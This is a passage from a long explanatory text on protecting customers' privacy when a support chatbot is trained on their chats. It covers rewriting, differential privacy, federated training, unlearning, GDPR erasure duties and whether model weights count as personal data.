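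Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of rewriting on their patient records. In the first, a model paraphrased each record and kept every medical fact. In the second, which they call privacy-aware, the prompt also told the model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible invented ones. They then fine-tuned two models on the results and measured the exposure of the made-up drug names.

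| Training data | Exposure in Qwen3.5-4B, bits | Exposure in gpt-oss-20b, bits | Drug names ranked first in Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the records | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% |

Paraphrasing alone left much of the risk because the paraphrases usually kept the drug name. Privacy-aware rewriting by a strong model brought the risk close to that of a model never trained on the records, and models fine-tuned on the rewritten records predicted new records only slightly less well than those trained on the originals. A weak rewriter helped much less. The strongest rewriters are commercial models, so a company that uses one has to send its raw chats to another company.

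Rewriting also fails occasionally, which the averages don't show. Zhao and colleagues rewrote every copy of a canary separately, so a canary that appeared 64 times gave the rewriter 64 chances to leave the drug name in. Among the canaries that appeared 16 times, the Qwen model wrote one drug name 0.5 percent of the time after privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, while it wrote the next most exposed name about once in a hundred billion tries. A customer who often writes to the support desk would likewise give the rewriter more chances to miss a personal detail.

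Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one printed example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's heart bypass to a different heart procedure, which protects her privacy but alters the medical facts. The weaker Qwen rewriter turned a failed early pregnancy into a "vesicular birth defect". In support chats, a similar error could teach the bot a wrong fee or a rule that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues used another model to grade the rewrites. Its privacy grades closely matched the measured leakage, but the rewrites it graded higher on quality tended to produce worse models. A company therefore has to train and test the bot to judge the quality of its synthetic chats.

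The study measured only whether models memorized the drug name, not whether someone could recognize a patient from a rewritten record. GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version of the printed record kept most of the patient's roughly thirty diagnoses and circumstances in their original order, so anyone with access to the hospital's files could probably still match it to her.

Rewriting a chat gives no formal privacy guarantee, however good the rewriter, and neither does summarizing and expanding it. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that attackers can sometimes tell from synthetic text which real records went into it. They point to two methods with a formal guarantee, both based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. In the first, which Yue and others published in 2023, the company trains the generator with differential privacy and then uses it to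 write new chats. The guarantee also covers those chats and any model trained on them.

The second method, by Xie and others in 2024, uses an existing model instead of training a generator. The model writes many candidate chats without access to the log. Each real chat counts as a vote for the candidates it most resembles. The company adds random noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the highest counts, and has the model write variations on them. Haskell's chat can shift the counts only slightly, and the noise hides that shift. In both methods, the guarantee covers only this controlled use of the log. If an engineer pastes a few real chats into the generator's prompt as examples of the right tone, those customers lose the protection.

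## Differentially private training and what it costs

Scrubbing protects only the details that the software finds. Differential privacy, which the last two methods for writing synthetic chats rely on, limits how much any one record can change the trained model. It therefore covers everything in Haskell's chat, including her account code, her father's dialysis and any details that nobody noticed.

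### What epsilon and delta limit

Suppose the broadband company could train its bot on its full log, and again on the same log without Haskell's chat. Training involves random choices, so each log could lead to many different models. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for any two datasets that differ by one record, in either order, and for any set S of possible models:

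Pr[one dataset gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the other dataset gives a model in S] + δ

S could be the set of models from which a particular thief would extract the code 7316. If the code is random and appears nowhere else, the thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extracting it from a model trained without her chat. Ignoring δ for now, the chance with the real model, which was trained on her chat, is at most e^ε ÷ 10,000.

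| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible chance of guessing the code in one try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit (the formula gives 220%) |

Because epsilon is an exponent, raising it from 5 to 8 makes the privacy limit about twenty times looser. The limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented, even if the attacker has the model's weights and every other chat in the log. A canary test can show only that a known attack failed. Most real attackers would learn far less than the limit allows.

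The protection also depends on how hard the detail was to guess. At an epsilon of 10, a random ten-digit number is still safe, because an attacker's chance of guessing it is at most about 1 in 450,000. Membership inference is much easier because there are only two possible answers. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a chat was in the training data could become 88 percent sure at an epsilon of 2, and 99.3 percent sure at 5. That hardly matters for a broadband company, but it would for an addiction helpline, where membership suggests that someone sought help.

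Delta is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. A program that published each of a million chats in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy differential privacy with a delta of 0.00001 and still release about ten complete chats. Developers therefore try to set delta well below one divided by the number of records.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

A company usually gets the guarantee by changing the training algorithm. The standard method, which Abadi and others published in 2016, is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, set out its equations. Ordinary training computes one combined gradient for a batch of chats, which is a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to lower the loss. DP-SGD does more work at each step:

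1. The software picks a random batch, giving each chat the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient, g, for every chat in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖ ÷ C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed limit. No clipped gradient is longer than C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size. The noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
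5. It updates the weights with the result.

If C and σ are both 1 and each chat in a batch of 1,000 pushes the weights by 0.1 toward the same general pattern, such as "move my" leading to "engineer", the pushes add up to 100, and noise of about 1 barely changes the total. Only Haskell's chat pushes the weights toward her code, and clipping limits that push to at most 1, so the noise can hide it.

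Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Simply adding up the epsilons of thousands of steps would give a uselessly large total. Accounting software gets a much smaller one by tracking the noise more precisely and by taking into account that a random batch usually leaves out any given chat. In practice, the company chooses epsilon and the software calculates how much noise to add. Using the finished model doesn't weaken the guarantee, even if the bot answers millions of customers, but going back to the chat log does. Sha and colleagues point out that testing on private data to decide which weights to train uses up part of the privacy budget.

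The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so averaging over a larger batch shrinks it. Google's VaultGemma, a model described below, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences and a σ of about 0.61. After averaging, the noise on each weight was about a millionth of C. With a batch of 64, it would have been about a hundredth of C, or 8,000 times larger. Large batches take a lot of computation, particularly because the software has to compute and clip a gradient for every sequence. Google used 2,048 chips, and each processed 64 groups of four sequences per update.

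### One conversation or one person

The definition refers to datasets that differ by one record, and the company decides what counts as a record. If it treats each conversation as one, an epsilon of 2 limits the effect of each of Haskell's five chats separately. All five contain her code, so a thief can benefit from all of them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the general rule. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one record, then for a person with k records the guarantee weakens to:

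epsilon = k × ε

delta = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

Haskell's epsilon is therefore 5 × 2 = 10, and at that value the guarantee no longer limits the chance of guessing her code. Her delta is also about 3,400 times larger. Tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD, so her actual guarantee may be better, but the company would have to calculate it. The epsilon of 2 in its privacy report would be accurate only for customers who wrote once.

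In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two emails in the training set and one sender had 5,049. With an epsilon of 1 per email, multiplying by the number of emails gives that sender an epsilon of 5,049.

A person-level guarantee treats everything from one customer as a single record. To provide it, the company can keep at most k chats per customer and add enough noise to cover k chats. It can instead pick a random batch of customers at each step, average the gradients of several chats from each customer, and clip each average. Chua and colleagues found that averaging generally worked slightly better, though capping is easier to add to existing software. They used averaging to fine-tune the smallest version of GPT-2 on Enron emails and book summaries, treating each email sender or book as a person. The table shows perplexity on new text, where lower is better.

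| Person-level epsilon | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No differential privacy | 18.6 | 24.1 |

On the emails, even a weak guarantee of ε = 8 raised perplexity by about half. The effect on the summaries was much smaller, perhaps because the model gained less from training on them. A support log is probably more like the emails, since many customers write once and a few write constantly.

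#### People who appear in other people's chats

A person-level guarantee limits the combined effect of each customer's chats, so its protection for someone mentioned in chats depends on how many customers mention them. Haskell's father didn't write any of the chats, but if only his daughter mentions his illness, the guarantee also limits what the model can learn about him. If he, his wife and a neighbor also contact the company and mention the dialysis, the guarantee treats them as four people, and the effects of their chats can add up. Support agents have even less protection, since one agent's name may appear in thousands of customers' chats.

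Lukas and colleagues argue more generally that differential privacy hides who supplied a record much better than it hides whom the record is about. In the study that tested scrubbing, they also fine-tuned their GPT-2 models with an epsilon of 8, treating each sentence or similar piece of text as a record, and generated about four million tokens from each model.

| Training data | Personal details found, ordinary training | Personal details found, epsilon 8 |
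|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Company emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Reviews of healthcare facilities | 13.6% | 6.5% |

These figures are for the largest model in the comparison. On court cases, 3 percent of the personal details the private model wrote were real, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary model, so an attacker would have had trouble telling which to trust. Details that recur across many records are the most likely to leak despite private training, because the guarantee covers each record separately. The private models rarely leaked long details. The researchers used software to recognize personal details, as in the scrubbing tests, so the percentages are approximate.

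### Training from scratch

A company that fine-tunes a model on its support log with differential privacy protects its customers, but not the people whose data went into the original model. Google addressed this in 2025 by training VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

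The guarantee covers individual sequences, not whole documents. The software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counted as a separate record. Under the simple rule of multiplying epsilon by the number of repeats, a sequence that appeared seven times would have an epsilon of 14.

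The researchers tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies, which they defined as continuations within 10 percent edit distance of the original. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had a detectable rate of copying. The test covers only long passages, so it would not have caught a leak of only an email address.

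Differentially private training made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
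| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years. General knowledge suffered most, plausibly because a model learns many facts from only a few documents each.

#### Compute, data and privacy

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allocate limited computing power under differential privacy. The researchers trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and fitted a curve that predicts the loss for other combinations. Adding compute generally improves ordinary models, but with differential privacy the gains stop unless the developer also adds data or accepts a larger epsilon. With 100 million people's data and an epsilon of 1, the loss barely fell beyond about 10^20 arithmetic operations, at which point the best model had 114 million weights.

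For the same compute, the best private model is also at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10^22 operations, it has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Choosing the right mix of model size, batch size and training steps took 5 to 100 times less compute than the configurations that McKenna and colleagues used for comparison, so a careless choice can make differential privacy seem to need more compute than it does.

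McKenna and colleagues give the example of a model with a billion weights. To train it optimally, a developer could collect data from a billion people, with a generous epsilon of about 10. This is an extreme case of the conflict between differential privacy and training on fewer records. A broadband company with a million customers couldn't sensibly train a general model from scratch this way. It would fine-tune an existing model instead, which McKenna and colleagues leave as an open question.

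### Fine-tuning with details that repeat

In November 2026, Noor, Lyu and Jiang tested private fine-tuning on four models with one or two billion weights (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*). They mixed 75,000 ordinary examples with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. During fine-tuning, the model had to complete each detail from text that didn't contain it, the condition in which OpenAI's researchers found the strongest memorization. Noor and colleagues then gave the model the same text and checked whether the detail appeared in its output.

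With an epsilon of 5, they extracted none of the 800 details in 9,600 attempts across four models and three training runs. The next table shows what ordinary training leaked and how private training affected accuracy. The accuracy columns cover sorting news stories into four topics and deciding which of three ways one sentence relates to another.

| Model | Leaked at 10 copies, ordinary | Leaked at 50 copies, ordinary | News accuracy, ordinary → private | Sentence accuracy, ordinary → private |
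|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 100% | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% | 100% | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 45.8% | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% |

On the sentence task, random guessing would score about 33 percent, so the private VaultGemma learned nothing useful. In a second set of experiments, the researchers tuned each model's settings for task performance, and scores on the news task fell less for three of the four models. VaultGemma fell from 90.7 to 83.3 percent, and Gemma-2-2B from 92.6 to 87.2 percent. LLaMA fell slightly more than before, from 90.1 to 76.0 percent. For some models, part of the drop therefore comes from poor settings.

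Clipping without noise protected much less than clipping with noise. It reduced LLaMA's leakage at 20 copies from 94.7 to 38.7 percent, but all the details still leaked at 50 copies. For Gemma-3-1B at 50 copies, clipping alone raised leakage from 61.7 to 83.3 percent.

Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at an epsilon of 5, a stronger result than the guarantee supports. Each copy counts as a separate record, so the simple rule is to multiply epsilon by the number of copies. A detail with 50 copies then has an epsilon of 250, which limits nothing. They also found no extraction at epsilons of 3 or 8, and accuracy was almost the same at all three levels. Attackers may achieve far less than a worst-case limit allows, but only the limit holds for attacks the researchers didn't try. They made one standard attempt per detail, plus ten random ones in a second test, and a persistent attacker could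 make many more.

The experiment also provides little evidence about customers who write once. With the settings in the table, ordinary training leaked at most 0.8 percent of the details that appeared once when the researchers made one attempt, and at most 2.2 percent when they made ten, so there was little leakage for noise to prevent. With the settings tuned for performance, ordinary training of Gemma-3-1B leaked about 30 percent of such details. The company would need to test its own settings before deciding that a single chat is safe without differential privacy.

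#### What small models leave open

The mathematical guarantee is the same for a model of any size, but the loss of accuracy may vary with size. In Noor and colleagues' test, the largest model lost the least accuracy on both tasks, which fits the idea that a more capable model needs to learn less from the private examples. But it was only twice as large as the others, and all four used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Sha and colleagues describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial even with such techniques. At an epsilon of 5, their method of training only selected layers raised the average accuracy of a model with 350 million weights from 65.0 to 67.3 percent on four language tasks.

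A support desk in late 2026 would probably fine-tune a much stronger model. That model might already know how to rebook a visit politely and lose little from the noise, or it might learn almost nothing from the company's chats. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

### Facts that the model gets wrong

Private training can also make a model's answers less accurate in ways that ordinary quality scores miss. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some created after the model's original training data ended. They then asked the model to write articles on those subjects and used software to split each article into claims and check them against Wikipedia.

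| Model | Correct claims, articles about AI | Correct claims, articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the gains from ordinary fine-tuning, and at an epsilon of 8 the model was slightly worse on AI than before fine-tuning. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Human reviewers found a larger effect when they checked whether the source article supported each claim. Among the better AI articles, they found support for 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's at an epsilon of 16.

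The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong. A company that judged its bot by perplexity would miss these errors. Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem partly to noise that spreads the model's probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. Knowledge from the original training changed little during private fine-tuning, so the damage was mainly to the learning of new facts.

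They also measured how often a new fact must appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At an epsilon of 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The invented facts filled fewer than 600 examples per epoch. A log of a million chats would need less noise for the same epsilon, so these thresholds probably overstate the problem at that scale.

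DP-SGD limits what a model learns from rare facts in the same way that it limits what it learns from rare personal details. A fault that affects three routers and an account code that belongs to one customer both appear in very few records. If 1 percent of the chats are in Polish, the noise should also hurt the bot's Polish more than its English. The broadband company can avoid part of this problem by keeping prices, rules and known faults in the documents the bot consults, and using DP-SGD only to teach it how to conduct a conversation.

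### Real conversations

In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested differentially private training on real messages people typed to chatbots. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. After removing duplicates and non-English text, they trained on 180,000 instructions.

They compared two approaches. In the direct one, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with seven billion weights on the real instructions and their answers, using DP-SGD with a modified update rule. In the other, they trained a larger LLaMA model with differential privacy to write instructions, and used it to generate a million. They sorted these into 1,000 groups by meaning, counted how many real instructions fell closest to each group, and added noise to the counts. They then kept generated instructions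 in proportion to the noisy counts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers in both approaches.

GPT-4 judged each finished model against a baseline trained on public instructions. A score of 50 percent would mean the model was no better than the baseline.

| Training data | Epsilon | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Real instructions | None | 68.9% |
| Real instructions, trained privately | 5.94 | 60.7% |
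| Invented instructions, unsorted | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Invented instructions, matched to the real mix | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Invented instructions, matched to the real mix | 5.98 | 67.8% |

Matching the mix added only 0.04 to epsilon, because the software needed just one set of noisy counts. The invented instructions probably did better than direct private training because the noise had to cover only the short instructions, not the long answers. This is the most encouraging result for a support desk, since it came from real chats and the loss was about one percentage point.

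But the guarantee covers each instruction separately. Someone who typed five would have an epsilon of about 30 by the simple rule. Removing duplicates wouldn't help if each instruction mentioned the same illness in different words. To protect Haskell as a person, the company would have to repeat the exercise with a person-level guarantee, and the experiment doesn't estimate what the company would lose by doing so.

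Companies have also put differential privacy into products. Lukas and colleagues cite Apple's QuickType keyboard suggestions, with two releases a day at an epsilon of 8 each, and Google models with the equivalent of 8.9. An epsilon of 8.9 would allow up to a 73 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit code in one try. These guarantees are much looser than VaultGemma's, although the numbers are comparable only if the unit of privacy is the same. Suggesting the next word is far easier than holding a conversation, so neither deployment shows that a private support bot would work well.

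### Keeping the logs on separate computers

In federated training, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A vendor could use it to build one support bot for ten broadband companies without copying any of their logs. Haskell's transcript would stay with her company, which reduces the risk of a breach at the vendor.

The combined model can still memorize her details, because each company's training lowers the loss on its own chats and the vendor adds the results together. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested whether one participant could extract another's data. Five simulated institutions jointly fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents. One then prompted the shared model with the text that came before personal details in its own files. It recovered up to 56.6 percent of the details that appeared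 only in another institution's files, most often names, addresses and birthdays.

That figure greatly overstates the leak, and the attacker needed about 45 million queries to reach it. Given the widest set of prompts, one of the original models already produced 4,611 of the 5,165 details that the jointly trained model revealed. Joint training therefore exposed at most 554 new details, about 6 percent of the other institution's total. The legal documents were public, and the original model may have trained on them. Masking the details before joint training barely reduced extraction, which suggests that much of the success came from earlier training or from guessing.

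Two models that hadn't trained on Chinese legal documents still produced 23 and 26 percent of the details after one round of joint training. Hu and colleagues don't report what those models produced before joint training, so some of those details may be guesses too. The evidence shows that federated training can leak data, but not how much.

A company can use both protections by clipping each participant's changes and adding noise before combining them. If the participants are customers' phones, this gives something close to a person-level guarantee, but if they are ten companies, hiding one company's contribution would require enormous noise.

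### Does a private model justify collecting the chats?

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals, but the company still has to collect, store and process every chat. Yu and colleagues point out that even if a company trains privately on real instructions, the people who label the data still read them. Their method gives labelers synthetic instructions instead, but the company must first train a generator on the originals. A thief who copies the raw log gets Haskell's code whatever the value of epsilon.

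Differential privacy also does not make a new purpose compatible with the old one. The sister company from earlier could train its lending tool with an epsilon of 0.5 and never reveal a chat. The tool could still learn from thousands of other customers that people who mention a sick parent tend to miss payments, and turn Haskell down for a loan. Differential privacy permits this because the tool would treat her almost the same way if her own chat had not been in the training data.

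Differential privacy can still help a company meet its other legal duties. A strong person-level guarantee is a real safeguard when the company weighs its interests against its customers'. Differential privacy also bears on the necessity test. If a private bot rebooks visits almost as well as an ordinary one, the company no longer has a good reason to let its model retain details about individuals. If the private bot performs much worse, the company has measured evidence for ordinary training, rather than just an assertion that it needs the data. The comparison should also include scrubbed and invented chats, since removing 7316 has no downside and differential privacy doesn't excuse leaving it in. McKenna and colleagues warn that user data may need protections besides differential privacy.

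A company might also argue that a privately trained model is anonymous. The argument is strongest when the guarantee covers everything from one person, epsilon is small, and few people appear in other people's chats. With a person-level epsilon of 2, nobody could use the model to raise the chance of guessing Haskell's code above 0.07 percent per try. The claim would be much more doubtful with a per-conversation epsilon of 8, because her five chats would bring her epsilon to 40. In either case the claim would apply only to the model, and the log would remain personal data for as long as the company kept it. The guarantee has the advantage over removing a customer's data after training that it is in place before anyone asks for deletion.

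## Deletion after training and the legal status of the model

Suppose Haskell agreed to let the broadband company train on her chats, and the company launched its support bot in March. In June she withdraws consent and asks the company to erase her data. Under the GDPR, her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but Article 17 requires the company to erase the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. If the company had relied on legitimate interest instead of consent, she would have to object to the use or show that it was unlawful. Her father could make a request too. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, a person can demand erasure of sensitive data if no exception allowed the company to process it.

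The company can respond in five ways, which remove different things.

| Response | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the log | The raw transcripts, including 7316 and the dialysis | Training copies, reviewers' copies and the model |
| Leave her chats out of the next model | Her influence on later models | The current bot, until the company replaces it |
| Retrain without her chats | Everything the weights learned from them | Old copies of the model, and any text it wrote for other training sets |
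| Unlearn | The model's tendency to write the targeted details | Details nobody targeted, and possibly traces of the others |
| Filter the bot's replies | The details in what customers see | The details in the weights |

### Deleting, retraining and filtering

To delete Haskell's chats from the training set, the company has to find them, which is harder if it scrubbed them well. If it replaced her name with an invented one and then deleted the raw log, nothing in the training set links the chats to her. The CNIL doesn't require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. A company that can't identify someone may say so, but it has to let the person provide information that could help. Haskell could forward the copy of the chat that the company emailed her, and the company could search for its wording.

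Article 19 also requires the company to tell anyone who received the data, such as the vendor, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The company must start again from a model that never trained on Haskell's chats, because further fine-tuning of the current bot would leave her details in place. Companies normally have a month to answer a request and can take two more if it is complex, so a company that rebuilds its bot every quarter can handle requests in batches and just about meet the extended deadline. The CNIL suggests filtering the bot's replies in the meantime.

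The CNIL accepts that retraining can be disproportionately expensive. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that gives correct information about them, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a man finds that an insurance model reveals the settlement he received, and the company must offer a solution. Haskell's case is much closer to the insurance example. Her details are private, and the company in her case only has to repeat a fine-tuning run, while the vendor of a general model might have to repeat months of pretraining.

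Copies of the old model may stay in use after a provider updates it. The CNIL wants providers to supply the updated model and, if necessary, to oblige clients by contract to use it. That is feasible when ten companies license a support bot, but if someone has published the weights, anyone may have copied them or built other models on them. The CNIL has a tool, updated in August 2026, for exploring which open-weight models were built from which others, but it can only help trace copies, not delete them.

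The CNIL prefers filters that apply a general rule masking personal data in replies over filters that use a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist can reveal the people on it. For example, if the bot will write any four-digit code except Haskell's, 7316, an attacker can find it by trying all 10,000. A support bot needs an exception to the general rule, since it has to write each customer's own email address in a confirmation. The company could allow details from the current customer's record and mask all other personal data.

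### Unlearning and other ways to reduce leaks

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. Szep and colleagues compared one unlearning method with three other ways of reducing leaks, using the German hospital records and invented financial documents described earlier. Two of those, differential privacy and regularization, work during fine-tuning. Their version of regularization alternates ordinary training steps with steps that discourage the model from predicting personal names.

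Unlearning and preference training both modify a model that has already been fine-tuned. Unlearning lowers the score of the word to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. Preference training shows the model an original passage and a copy with the personal details masked, and trains it to prefer the masked copy.

The table shows results for a Llama model with one billion weights. On the hospital records, the attacker had the text before each name and the name's first letter. The task score measures how closely the model's care plans matched the real ones. On the financial documents, the attacker had only the preceding text, and the task was to classify the document.

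| Method | Hospital task score | Names recovered, hospital | Financial accuracy | Names recovered, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 | 12.1% | 3,402 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 87.2% | 3,601 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 74.8% | 3,563 |
| Regularization | 0.677 | 6,841 | 81.1% | 3,297 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 76.2% | 2,717 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 79.2% | 2,616 |

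The hospital figures are averages over several training runs, except those for the untouched model and for regularization, which come from one run. Regularization failed badly on the hospital records, which Szep and colleagues attribute to the conflict between its two training goals. The 6,841 recoveries involved only 142 different names, but ordinary fine-tuning revealed about 14 names.

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40 percent, which slightly understates their effect. The model already produced 25 names before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added about 21, and differential privacy removed all but two or three of those. In the hospital comparison, however, every model except the regularized one revealed between 13 and 15 different names on average, including the model that had never trained on the records, so there was little memorization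 for any method to remove.

The ranking also changed with the test. On the financial documents, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 12 points and barely reduced the leak. When the attacker could make 32 random attempts at each hospital name in a single run, it recovered 1,109 names from the differentially private model, compared with 849 after ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training did best with a larger Llama model of eight billion weights, where it left three recoverable names, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701.

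None of this tests an erasure request. Szep and colleagues ran the unlearning software on a fifth of the names in the hospital records, none of which appeared in their leak tests, so they measured whether forgetting some people teaches a model to withhold others. Haskell needs the company to remove one person's details, and the company needs everything else to stay the same.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, aim at individual details. They attack the model to find details that it reproduces, and then change the weights so that it writes a dummy value instead, such as mail@domain.com. For each detail, the software works out how the model's final internal state would have to change to produce the dummy. It divides that change among the layers according to how much each one contributed to the original answer, and calculates an edit for each layer:

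Δ = (V* − V₀) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* represents the passages that trigger the memorized details, V₀ is what the layer currently returns for them, and V* is what it should return. K₀ represents ordinary text, which the researchers sampled from Wikipedia, and keeps the edit from disturbing the model's other knowledge. The calculation doesn't require retraining the model.

The researchers tested the method on three open models of up to six billion weights, all trained on the Pile, using email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from that dataset. The edits reduced the number of leaked details in a range of settings, in some cases to zero, and left the models' general language ability intact.

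The method can edit only information the company has found. To remove the code 7316, the company needs the code itself and the words that came before it, so until the edit is finished it must keep the data it has promised to erase. The method would also struggle to remove information about the father's dialysis, because the model could reveal it in many different wordings.

### Checking that a model has forgotten

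The proper comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained without the chat, but a company that has the retrained model can use it instead. Otherwise, the company has to judge whether the unlearning worked from the unlearned model alone.

Exposure measurements can't settle the question for a single customer. A model that never trained on Haskell's chat would have a probability of about 2^(−e) of showing an exposure of at least e bits for her code by luck. Suppose that after unlearning the company measures an exposure of 3 bits, which puts 7316 in about 1,250th place. A model that had never seen the code would rank it at least that high one time in eight, so the company can't tell whether a trace remains or the rank is luck.

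Unlearning also fails if it pushes the code too far down the list. If 7316 ends up in last place, an attacker who knows how the company handles erasure requests will look there.

The company can get better evidence about whether the unlearning method works than about whether it worked for any one customer. It could plant 200 canaries, unlearn 100 of them, and compare the ranks of those 100 with the ranks of 100 invented codes that it never used in training. If the ranks are similar, the method probably works on details of that kind. This test doesn't require keeping any customer's code. The company should repeat it after each further round of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

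A customer has even less evidence of whether the model still contains her data. If the bot still writes Haskell's address, it may have gotten the address from somewhere other than the weights, and if it doesn't, she may have asked the wrong question. The CNIL recommends that a company that can't rule out memorization tell the person so.

### Whether a model is personal data

Haskell's rights extend to the trained model only if the model is itself personal data. If it is, the company needs a legal basis to store and run the model, and has to answer requests about what it contains. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR covers the log and the bot's conversations but not the weights.

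The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. A model splits a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how such fragments relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person. The authority finds nothing in the weights that does this. On this view, a customer can't demand erasure from the model, though she can object to what the chatbot writes about her, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

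The argument holds for "ller", which follows "Mü" because Müller is a common name in Germany, but not for 7316. A model that reliably writes that code after Haskell's name has stored a fact about her, in whatever numerical form.

The EDPB came to a different conclusion in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. It considers that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must pose an "insignificant" likelihood, for every person in the training data, both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The GDPR's usual test of reasonably likely means applies, and it covers people who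 were never supposed to have the model.

The two authorities disagree less about the law than they seem to. Both rely on a 2016 judgment, *Breyer*, in which the Court of Justice held that the risk of identifying someone is insignificant if doing so would be illegal or take disproportionate effort. Hamburg's authority argues that extraction attacks take expertise and access to the original training data, and may break German law. Newer evidence weakens the point about effort, at least for fine-tuned models, since Furukawa and Oprea needed only a name and an ordinary commercial interface for their attack. Hamburg's authority is right, though, that a correct answer doesn't prove the model stores the data.

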